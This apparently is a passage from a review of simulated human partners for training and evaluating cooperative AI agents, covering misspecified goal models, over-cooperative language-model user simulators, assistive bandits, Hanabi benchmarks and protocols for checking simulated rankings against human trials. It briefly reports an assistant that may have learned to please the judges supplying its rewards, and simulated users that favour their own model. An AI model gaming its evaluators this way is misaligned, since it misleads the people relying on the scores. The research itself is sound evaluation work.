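Even an agent that tracks its uncertainty can go wrong when the person's goal is missing from its list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* that such methods estimate which listed goal is correct without checking whether any of them is. Suppose the person moving towards the plates wants to pack them for a picnic, but the helper considers only setting the table and stocking the fridge. With β = 2, the helper is 98% sure after two moves that the person wants to set the table, because Bayes' rule compares only the goals on the list.

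Bobu and colleagues studied people who push a robot arm to correct its movement. If a push isn't an efficient way to achieve any goal the robot knows, their robot treats it as probably irrelevant and learns less from it. An in-person trial in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* confirmed that this reduced unintended learning, though the robot still doesn't learn the goal it was missing. A missing action can cause similar problems in coordination, as it did with the cooks that never learned to use tomatoes.

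### Users who are too cooperative

The strongest evidence since 2025 comes from language models that play the user in a conversation. These models are easy to prompt and their messages are fluent, but they make the agent's job too easy.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, and 31 simulated users then did the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as users, and reached 77.8% with the best of them. Simulated customers tended to give all their details at once, where a person might say only that they needed help with a return. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. When something went wrong,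 simulated customers often changed course politely instead of complaining.

The distortion varies by task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used the shop tasks with participants in four countries. Simulated users made the agent's scores too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on the hardest ones. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every simulated score would therefore correct some results and worsen others.

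Both studies measured a finished agent, so they don't show how training with such users affects an agent. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning and changed only the simulated user. One simulated user was a language model told to play a person, and another was the same model after further training on real people's messages to chatbots. Language-model judges scored each conversation. Then 283 people worked on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side for at least five turns, choosing the better reply each time.

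| Assistant | Judges' score with role-playing user | Judges' score with user trained on human messages | Comparisons with the untrained assistant that people decided in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
| Trained with role-playing user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with user based on human messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

The two trained assistants look equally good when tested with the role-playing user. Their scores differ by nearly 10 points with the other user, and people agreed with that ranking. But the second test overstated the weaker assistant's improvement, showing a 12-point gain over the untrained version when people had no preference between the two. This may be because the judges who scored the tests also supplied the training rewards, so the assistant may have learned to please them.

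Larger models trained on human messages produced significantly better assistants, but larger role-playing models did not. Giving the role-player a personality trait, such as impatience, helped in automated tests but did not close the gap with models trained on human messages. People did not try the assistants trained with these improved role-players, so the result from human users applies only to the simplest role-player.

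*MIMESIS* (2026) goes further in correcting the simulated user, training it on human conversations and then rewarding it for showing 13 realistic behaviours at suitable moments. Across eight environments, agents trained with this 9-billion-parameter user did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine unfamiliar user models. The test users are also models, though, and may share habits that people don't have.

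### Helping someone who is still learning

A simulated partner can also be wrong about what the person knows. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied an agent that helps someone discover what they like. In each of 50 rounds, the person suggests one of four options, each with an unknown chance of yielding 1 point. The agent sees the suggestion and decides which option the pair will take. Only the person sees the result, so the agent can learn about these chances only from the person's later suggestions.

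The researchers trained agents with different simulated people, then paired each agent with every type. Four of the six types were:

- The greedy learner usually suggests the option with the best average so far, and otherwise picks at random.
- The win-stay learner suggests the same option again after a payment and a different one after a failure.
- The Thompson learner suggests each option as often as it is likely to be the best, given the results so far.
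- The informed person already knows the best option and occasionally slips.

The table shows how many points the agent's help added or cost, compared with leaving the person alone.

| Person in the test | Agent trained with greedy | Agent trained with win-stay | Agent trained with Thompson | Agent trained with informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | +2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay | +0.94 | +3.75 | +0.80 | −1.97 |
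| Thompson | +0.33 | +0.66 | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Informed | +0.24 | +1.17 | +1.24 | +1.46 |

An agent trained with the informed person left all three learners worse off than they were without help. It had no reason to learn that an early suggestion may be a guess. Chan and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, this mistake can last forever. If the agent always takes the option that a greedy learner has suggested most often, the pair can settle on a poor one. The learner then gets no new results from the alternative, so they keep suggesting the poor option and the agent keeps taking it.

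The win-stay learner does badly alone but is the easiest to help, because each suggestion shows whether the last option gave a reward. The strongest learner, which follows a near-optimal strategy, was the worst training partner. The agent trained with it harmed five of the six types of learner, including the strongest learner itself, while the agent trained with the greedy learner helped five of the six. A designer who doesn't know how people learn would do better to choose a training partner by comparing how agents trained with each type perform with all the types than to pick the most capable learner.

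This design comes closest to testing how an inaccurate simulated partner biases a trained agent, because the agent had to act as well as infer. But every person in it was simulated with a short formula, and nobody has shown which column would do best with real people.

### Literal and pedagogic people

Researchers have studied errors in the simulated partner's depth of reasoning with both a proof and human data. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) consider a robot that learns what someone wants by watching them. A literal person just pursues the goal, while a pedagogic person also chooses actions that make the goal clear to a robot that interprets actions literally. If walking on the grass is allowed, a literal person may take either the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person takes the grass to show that it is allowed. If a literal person takes the pavement in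 this situation, a pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, will wrongly conclude that grass is forbidden.

Call the literal person and robot H₀ and R₀, and the pedagogic ones H₁ and R₁. Let U be the payoff that the two share. Milli and Dragan prove that

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first and last steps hold because each robot is the best response to its own kind of person. The middle step holds because a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The proof covers any game in which both players want the same thing, so it applies to coordination as well as to inferring goals.

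Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is the safer choice, which is right for the worst case but doesn't follow for regret or the average payoff. Suppose the four payoffs, in the order above, are 10, 5, 4.9 and 4.8. The literal robot loses 5 points by misjudging a pedagogic person, while the pedagogic robot loses only 0.1 by misjudging a literal one. If half of all people are pedagogic, the pedagogic robot averages 7.4 and the literal robot 4.95.

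The human data support the literal robot more clearly than the proof does. In an earlier experiment, 60 people walked through grids with tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or carried a penalty. Some people earned points only for their own walk, while others also earned points for how well another person learned from watching them. Milli and Dragan had robots infer from these walks which of eight combinations of safe and penalised colours was correct. The literal robot was slightly more accurate even with people who were trying to teach, though that difference wasn't significant. The pedagogic robot had been more accurate with simulated teachers.

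One reason is that teachers differ. The pedagogic model described only 70% of them better than the literal model did. In a simulation of that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But 90% was still higher than the literal robot's accuracy in simulation, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in ways nobody has identified.

A model that predicted the teachers' actions better did not help the robot either. Milli and Dragan give a small example with two goals and three actions. One model assigns the observed actions four times the probability that the other does, but assigns the true goals a lower combined probability (0.125 versus 0.148). The first model's advantage comes from actions that already identify the goal, and it is less informative about the one ambiguous action. Poor prediction can still cancel the benefit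 of a partner that reasons more deeply, as it probably did when a level-2 rescuer did no better than a level-1 rescuer.

### Whether better models are worth the effort

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how errors in a model of people affect a program that uses it to infer what people want from their actions. If a slightly wrong model could always lead to a disastrous inference, improving the model would be pointless.

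The first theorem shows that in any task with continuous actions, and for any set of recorded actions, there can be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose goal the program gets badly wrong. This person has a very strong habit that appears only if they have one particular goal, and only within a tiny range around the recorded actions. The range is so narrow that the habit barely changes the person's overall behaviour. But the program infers the goal from exactly those actions, and its model leaves out the habit that makes them strong evidence for that goal.

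Such a person is unlikely to exist. Hong and colleagues' second theorem excludes them by assuming that people's choices respond smoothly to their goals. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a reward rises, it can't become attractive again as the reward rises further. The average squared error in the inferred reward is then at most

(2/c) · KL( people ‖ model )

where c measures how strongly choices respond to goals, and the KL divergence is averaged over the situations that people actually reach. Halving the model's error halves this limit.

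The experiments agree with the second theorem, since small errors in the model led to small errors in the inferred goal in every case. In three grid worlds, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about later rewards. In Lunar Lander, they misjudged the engines or hadn't finished learning to fly.

The team then recorded ten people flying the lander and trained a clone on all the flights. Many of the pilots did not allow for gravity and crashed before reaching the pad. As the researchers gradually changed the program's model of the pilot from near-perfect to more like the clone, the program's estimate of where the pilot wanted to land steadily improved. However, the clone stood in for the human pilots, so the test left out differences among the ten and anything the clone had failed to copy.

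This is good evidence that better models help a program infer goals, but the result doesn't carry over directly to training partners. Hong and colleagues measure the model's error in situations people reach, while a learning agent can lead its partner into other situations. The result also conflicts less than it seems to with Milli and Dragan's example, because the theorem only shows that a better model lowers an upper bound on the error. A better model can still do worse than its rival while staying under that bound.

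### Finding the errors that matter

A designer can't remove every difference between the partner and people, and doesn't need to. The aim is to find the errors that change what the agent does. The following procedure starts with the cheapest checks:

1. **Cross-evaluate on rival models.** Build at least three partners on different assumptions, train an agent with each, and test every agent with every partner, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with their Minecraft builders. If one agent does well with all of them, the disagreements between the models may not matter. If an agent excels only with its own partner, it has probably learned that partner's quirks. Use a different scoring method from the one used in training, since Suh and colleagues' judges saw an improvement that people did not.

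2. **Vary one assumption at a time.** Change a single parameter or rule, retrain the agent, and record how much the original agent loses compared with the new one. A change in the original agent's score alone would mix harmless errors with harmful ones. Nofshin and colleagues broke the assumptions of their patient model in this way. Large random changes in how likely patients were to give up at the very start made almost no difference to the coach. A wrong measure of the patient's distance from recovery made it clearly worse than a coach that didn't use the model. They did not combine errors, so a designer should also test the most harmful ones together.

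3. **Inspect the situations where the agent relies on its partner.** For each common situation, replace the partner's expected action with the least helpful one that a person might plausibly take, and calculate how much reward the pair loses. At the doorway, the loss is 10 points if the agent goes and zero if it waits. Rank the situations by this loss multiplied by how often they occur. Then check how many human recordings cover the top of the list. A model's predictions there may be little more than guesses.

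4. **Run a small human pilot.** Put people in the situations at the top of the list and count what they do, because a total score would need many more games to reveal the same error. If 27 of 30 people yield at the doorway, the 95% interval for p runs from about 0.74 to 0.97, so the agent should go. If 15 yield, it runs from 0.33 to 0.67, and the designer needs more people. Around 100 would bring the margin down to 10 points. An agent that has learned to wait will produce no such data, so have it go in some of the pilot games, provided that a collision would be harmless.

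5. **Refit the partner and retrain the agent.** Adjust its parameters or add the missing goal, action or reaction. Then repeat the earlier checks, since a repair can cause new errors. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a simulated customer's instructions to match their findings, some features of its behaviour became more human, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The retrained agent will also treat people differently, and they may respond in ways the first pilot never recorded. People who used to yield may stop once the agent always goes first, so the second pilot needs the new agent and new participants.

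## Testing agents with simulated partners and checking the ranking against human trials

A simulated partner can also help a team choose among finished agents. Suppose a team has twelve agents but can test only three with people. It could run all twelve with a simulated partner and send the best three to the human trial. This works only if the simulation ranks the agents in roughly the order a human trial would, which is different from giving accurate scores or behaving like a person.

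### Score, order and behaviour

The table shows soups per game for three agents, first with people and then with two simulated partners.

| Agent | With people | With partner 1 | With partner 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.4 | 12.4 | 8.0 |
| B | 8.2 | 12.2 | 8.2 |
| C | 8.0 | 12.0 | 8.4 |

Nearly accurate scores can still rank agents in the wrong order when the agents are close. Every score with partner 2 is within 0.4 soups of the true score, but the order is reversed, whereas the scores with partner 1 are all 4 soups too high and the order is right.

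A simulated partner can produce either result without behaving like a person. Partner 1, for example, might be a tireless planner that adds 4 soups to any team's total. A partner that matches people on almost every move could still fail to produce either result, because its few mismatches may come where the agents depend on their partner.

A team can pick the best of several agents if tests with simulated partners rank them correctly. The simulated scores must also be accurate if the team wants to promise that people will deliver eight soups with an agent. The team needs simulated partners that behave realistically to find out why an agent fails or to train the next one.

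### What a rank correlation can show

Researchers usually measure rank agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. Rank the n agents from 1 to n in each test, and let d be the difference between an agent's two ranks. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / ( n · (n² − 1) )

Identical orders give 1, reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give 0 on average. Suppose five agents finish as follows.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
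|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in simulation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank with people | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| d² | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Two pairs of neighbours have swapped places, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. With only five agents, this is not strong evidence that the rankings are related. Five agents can finish in 120 orders, and eight of those agree with the simulation at least this well: the identical order, four with one pair of neighbours swapped, and three with two pairs swapped. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of 0.8 or more would occur with probability 8/120, a one-sided p-value of about 0.07. A common approximation, though crude for so few agents, gives a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 0.99. With 16 agents and the same correlation, the interval would run from about 0.5 to 0.93.

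Adding a very weak agent raises the correlation without making the simulation any better at separating the other agents. If a sixth agent moves at random and comes last in both tests, ρ rises from 0.80 to 0.89. Noise in the human trial lowers the correlation, so a low value can result from a small trial. If one agent is truly one soup better than another and each agent's average in the human trial has a standard error of one soup, the trial will put them in the wrong order 24% of the time.

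The correlation also doesn't measure how much a ranking mistake lowers the score with human partners. In the example, A scores highest in simulation, but people do better with B. The difference could be a negligible 0.1 soups or a substantial 3, and ρ would be 0.8 in both cases. A team should therefore also report the selection loss, which is the highest human score among the agents minus the human score of the agent that won in simulation.

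### Small comparisons in coordination tasks

Several of the studies described earlier ran the same agents with simulated partners and with people.

| Study | Agents | People | Did the order hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues, Overcooked | 3 | 60 | The same agent did best overall |
| *Watch-And-Help*, household tasks | 3 | 12 | Yes |
| NOPA, household tasks | 3 | 10 | Yes |
| GOMA, household tasks | 4 | 12 | The best helper stayed first; a helper that mentioned random objects lost its small lead over a silent one |
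| MindZero, household tasks | 3 | 12 | The top two changed places, within the margin of error |
| Seow and colleagues, rescue task | 4 | 194 | The level-2 partner's advantage over level 1 disappeared |
| *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, describing pictures | 4 | 586 | The best speaker stayed first; the untrained speaker rose from joint last to second |

People tried only three or four agents in each study. A random ranking of three agents would match the human ranking one time in six, and a random ranking of four would match it one time in 24. The simulations usually identified an agent that was much better or much worse than the rest. The simulated and human rankings differed mostly on agents that performed similarly, which is where a team most needs a test.

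Tests with artificial partners can also miss a failure entirely. The prompt that Jones and colleagues refined on pairs of GPT-5 copies worked very well between copies but much less well with people. The Lunar Lander study's planned trial with 100 people would add a comparison of agents trained in different ways.

### The Hanabi challenge

*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) aims to replace separate tests like these with one that every team can use. It provides four simulated Hanabi players as test partners, two for two-player games and two for three-player games.

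The researchers first cloned human play from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games recorded on the website hanab.live. They then improved each clone by self-play while penalising departures from the original. The training minimises

(1 − λ) · (reinforcement learning loss) + λ · KL( clone ‖ simulated player )

with λ between 0.1 and 0.3. The penalty turned out to be essential. One three-player clone scored 7.2 with copies of itself and 18.9 with two of the finished simulated players. A version trained with λ = 0 reached only 6.9 with the same two players, because it had lost the human conventions.

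The team checked the simulated players in three ways:

- Clones scored far higher with the simulated players than with copies of themselves, which suggests that the simulated players had kept the clones' conventions.
- In two-player games, the simulated players' most probable move was the one a person had made 63% of the time, compared with about 67% for the clones.
- When a hint was possible, the two-player versions gave one 45% and 48% of the time, and people 47%. They also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.

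All three checks use recordings of people playing with other people, or clones made from those recordings. They therefore provide little evidence of how closely the simulated players match people when an unfamiliar agent does something odd, as happens in the test. The recorded players were also skilled: they followed a written system of conventions and averaged 23.1 points in two-player games. Their lowest score was 1, so the recordings include no game in which a pair lost all three lives and scored zero. The simulated players thus represent experienced hobbyists who share a system, and a beginner may respond to the same agent very differently.

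The researchers released 3,079 of the games but keep the simulated players on their own server so that developers can't train agents directly against the players' quirks. A team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games. Privileged access raised scores in the paper's own tests, where an agent trained with a clone built from the released games scored 19.4 and one trained with a clone built from the full data scored 22.6, almost as much as the simulated players score together.

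The table shows the first two-player results. Lower prediction error means a better forecast of people's moves in games kept out of training.

| Agent | Score with simulated players | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.0 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone | 19.4 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.0 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 | 7.81 |
| Clone improved by reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 0.96 |
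| Self-play | 10.2 | 12.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.9 | – |
| Clone | 2.1 | 0.86 |

Off-belief learning uses no human data and trains in levels, starting from play that relies only on the facts of the game. DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, played 100 games instead of 1,000. Ranking these agents by how well they predict people would have put the clone first, although it was by far the worst partner.

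Nobody has yet shown that people would rank the agents in this order. The paper leaves play between people and the simulated players to future work, and the agents on its leaderboard did not play with people either. Other-Play's scores can be loosely compared across studies. It scored 13.9 here and 8.6 with the clone that Cui and colleagues used, and *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) cites an average of 15.8 with members of a board game club. These figures show how much a Hanabi score depends on the partner, but they do not prove either simulation wrong, because the three agents came from separate training runs and their partners knew different conventions.

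### Agents that score well and agents that people like

A ranking by score may not match people's preferences. The 2021 paper also reports that people considered rule-based Hanabi agents better teammates, although learned agents scored slightly higher. Ho Chit Siu and colleagues similarly found that same year that people did not necessarily prefer the agent they scored higher with.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, followed this up with a study of eight agents and 241 people. They first had the agents play one another and measured their scores and habits, such as how often an agent discarded a card despite having enough information to tell it was playable. People then played with the agents and rated them.

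An agent's joint score with a person only weakly predicted how much that person liked the agent. Scores in self-play and cross-play were weak to moderate predictors. Three other measures predicted preferences better: the variety of an agent's actions, its avoidance of moves that look irrational, and its ability to work with other kinds of agent. Eight agents, one of which moved at random, are too few to settle which of these measures would predict preferences for new agents.

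The artificial tests also ranked the agents differently. The agent with the best self-play score, 24.2, averaged only 13.5 with other kinds of agents, behind three of its rivals. A team that tests with only one type of partner may just be choosing the agent that suits that type.

### Simulated customers: scores and behaviour

The largest comparisons with people use language models as simulated users. These models are fitted to data rather than built as cognitive models, so their faults will differ from those of a planner with limited memory. The studies are still useful because they include enough people to measure scores, rankings and behaviour separately.

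Seshadri and colleagues kept the agent fixed and changed only the language model that simulated the customer. On the same 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. If two teams tested their agents with different simulated customers, a gap of about 9 points could come entirely from the choice of simulated customer.

The human trial used 18 tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The researchers set the levels by how many times the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, from zero to five, so the average success rate in simulation was 50% by design. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The typical gap at a given level was 15.1 points, but the averages differed by only about 5 points because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out.

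Some of the gap on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. The team chose these tasks because the agent had failed all five attempts, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% would do that about a third of the time. But people succeeded on 30.8% of attempts at these tasks, which is probably too often for chance to explain the whole gap.

The simulation was also less accurate for some people than for others. For speakers of Standard American English, the agent's success rate was 50.6% and the typical gap was 11.7 points. For speakers of African American Vernacular English, the figures were 39.4% and 20.3 points. Among people aged 55 and over, the success rate was 52.1% for Standard American English speakers and 33.4% for African American Vernacular English speakers, although the latter group had only 22 participants. A change that helped one group and hurt the other could therefore improve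 the agent's simulated score while more people failed.

Zhou and colleagues compared their 451 human customers with the simulated ones in six ways and combined the results into an index from 0 to 100. Four of the comparisons cover behaviour: style, and how users give information, ask for clarification and react to errors. The fifth compares the agent's success rates at each level of difficulty, and the sixth compares users' ratings afterwards. The best of 31 simulated users scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another in the same way.

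A simulated customer can produce nearly the right success rates for an agent without writing like a real customer. With GPT-4o as the customer, the typical error in the agent's success rate was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between groups of people. On the style part of the index, however, GPT-4o scored 31.5, compared with 87.4 for people.

Even with real customers, the scoring rule can be wrong. A program marked each conversation as a success only if the database ended in exactly the expected state. The customers judged 70.6% of the marked failures to be successful, and a third of the marked successes to be failures or only partly successful. More realistic simulated partners would not correct the scoring rule. Both studies tested only one agent with people, so neither could check whether simulation ranks agents correctly.

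### Simulated users and the order of assistants

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) compared nine assistants. In 909 conversations, 107 people got help with a mathematics problem or a document and then rated the assistant. GPT-4o then played the users. When it had only basic information about the task, the resulting ratings correlated with people's at 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for documents. When it also had a profile of the person's style or preferences, the correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70, at under 3% of the cost of a human trial.

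Those correlations compare 27 groups, each combining one of nine assistants with one of three difficulty levels or document types. Suppose everyone rates easy problems above medium ones and medium ones above hard ones, whichever assistant they use. A simulation that got the levels right but reversed the order of the assistants within every level would still reach ρ = 0.78. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a correlation of 0.77 can't rule it out. In the document task, people also gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two weak ones, so there was little order to recover.

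*EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks 15 language models by how well they handle emotional conversations, such as comforting someone or refusing a refund. A simulated user starts with a level of distress and a level of trust, and both change after each reply. The model's score depends on their final levels. Then 42 annotators played the same users in 4,416 comparisons, each time talking to two unnamed models side by side and choosing the better one.

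The human ranking correlated at 0.82 with the ranking from one simulated user, Qwen3-Max, and at 0.70 with the ranking from another, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each figure excludes the model that played the user, because both simulated users favoured their own model. Qwen3-Max, for example, ranked third when it also played the user, eleventh when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, and eighth with people.

With 14 models in each comparison, the 95% intervals for the two correlations are about 0.50 to 0.94 and about 0.25 to 0.90. Two small models raise both correlations because they came last in every ranking. Without them, the correlations calculated from the published ranks are 0.71 and 0.52.

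The selection loss was moderate. Claude-Sonnet-4.6 ranked first with both simulated users but fourth with people, who ranked Gemini-3.1-Pro first. The published ratings imply that people would prefer Gemini-3.1-Pro to Claude-Sonnet-4.6 in about 60% of direct comparisons. People's second choice, Gemini-3-Flash, ranked eighth and tenth in simulation, so a team that sent only the top five from simulation to a human trial would have missed it.

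The two simulated rankings agreed with each other (correlation 0.93) more closely than either agreed with people. They probably share some errors, which adding a third language model might not reveal. After reading sample dialogues, the researchers suggested that people gave more credit to models that spoke as if they were on the user's side.

### Testing the tests

A simulated user may score well on a test of realism only because the test missed its faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues examined this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026) by planting faults in simulated users. They took real sessions in which people and agents had made things such as web apps, and had a language model replay the user's part with new agents. They then introduced ten faults, one at a time, such as changing the goal, dropping requirements, stopping early, approving broken work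 or favouring one agent.

A test suite counted as catching a fault if at least one of its measures reliably fell. Of the ten faults, the suites adapted from two earlier projects, SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, each caught six, and the suite adapted from a third, VISTA, caught five. None caught the favouritism fault, although it changed the agents' ranks. The suites' combined scores were higher for simulated users that approved broken work than for unaltered ones.

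The team's own suite caught all ten faults, but the same people designed the faults and the suite, and a fault counted as caught if any one measure fell. The suite was much weaker at screening single conversations. With a threshold that let through 5% of the replays with faults in the user's goal, requirements or manner, its best measure kept only 10% of the unaltered replays. One of the faults, cutting sessions short, made the simulation look more realistic because the unaltered simulated users took more turns than people did.

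The researchers then applied their suite to six simulated users in 351 sessions. The ranking score measures how well the results agree with a reference order of nine agents. The population fidelity score compares overall patterns of behaviour, and the individual fidelity score measures whether each replay keeps the original person's goal, requirements and manner.

| Simulated user | Ranking | Population fidelity | Individual fidelity |
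|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulated user led in all three columns. The one from SimulatorArena was best at ranking, putting 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the reference order. The profile-based user built on Sonnet 5 behaved more like people but got only 26 pairs right. With nine agents, a difference of four pairs could be chance. The reference order comes from a language model's labels of real users' reactions, not from a direct human ranking. The same model labelled the simulated reactions, so shared labelling errors may have raised the agreement.

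MIMESIS came last, although it had been a better training partner than GPT-5.5 in its developers' tests. A simulated user that is good for training agents may therefore be a poor choice for ranking trained agents.

One pair of replays shows how a ranking can go wrong without any planted fault. A simulated user asked for a complete package for a video channel, including a logo and a banner. One agent delivered both image files and the other supplied only text prompts for making them elsewhere, but the simulated user called both results perfect.

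### A testing protocol

The evidence supports using simulated partners to narrow a field of agents, but not yet to pick a winner among close rivals. The following protocol lets a team find out how much its own simulation can decide:

1. **Write down the decision first.** State which agents are in competition, whether the team will rank them by score or by preference, and how large a selection loss it can accept, such as half a soup per game. To measure how people experience the teamwork, use an existing questionnaire. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) developed two rating scales with data from 409 participants, 94 of whom played Hanabi with a person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent.

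2. **Hold out partner models.** Use at least two partners that took no part in training and rest on different assumptions, such as a planner with human delays and a hybrid fitted to recordings of other people. Give every agent the same partners and starting positions. Keep one partner back until the agents are final and limit the number of runs, as the Hanabi challenge does, since repeated testing favours agents that suit the partner's quirks.

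3. **Choose the human subset before seeing any human results.** Take agents from the top, middle and bottom of the simulated ranking, some that are close together, and any on which the held-out partners disagree. Testing only the top three can't reveal a good agent that the simulation placed eighth. Zhou and colleagues recommend a set of tasks that covers each domain and includes easy and hard ones. Recruit from every group that the agent will serve.

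4. **Have each person play with every agent being compared, if time allows.** Suppose scores vary between games with a standard deviation of 3 soups, and two games by the same person correlate at 0.5. To measure the difference between two agents to within one soup, a team needs about 35 people who play with both, or 140 who play with one each. Vary the order of the agents and don't tell people which one they have.

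5. **Put an interval on the rank agreement.** Draw people at random with replacement, keep all of each person's games together, recalculate the human ranking and its correlation with the simulation, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results show the uncertainty due to the choice of people. To apply the conclusion to future agents, resample the agents too. Calculate the correlation separately for each type of task, repeat it without the obviously weak agents, and report the selection loss beside it.

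6. **Check the scoring as well as the partner.** If a program or a language model scores the games, compare its verdicts with those of the people who played. Several judges who agree are not enough. In Caban (2026), *Measurement Without Validity*, the argument is that judges who all see the same distorted conversations can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing.

7. **Let simulated results decide only under conditions fixed in advance.** A reasonable rule has five. The held-out partners all select the same agent. Its lead is at least as large as the leads that held up with people. The interval for rank agreement lies above 0.5. The new agents come from training methods that the human subset included. A wrong choice would be cheap and easy to reverse. A team that can test only five agents with people will rarely meet the third condition, so it should use the simulation to draw up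 a shortlist and let people make the final choice. Claims about how well people will do with an agent, or whether it is safe, always need a human trial. Repeat the human check whenever the partner model, the type of agent or the intended users change.
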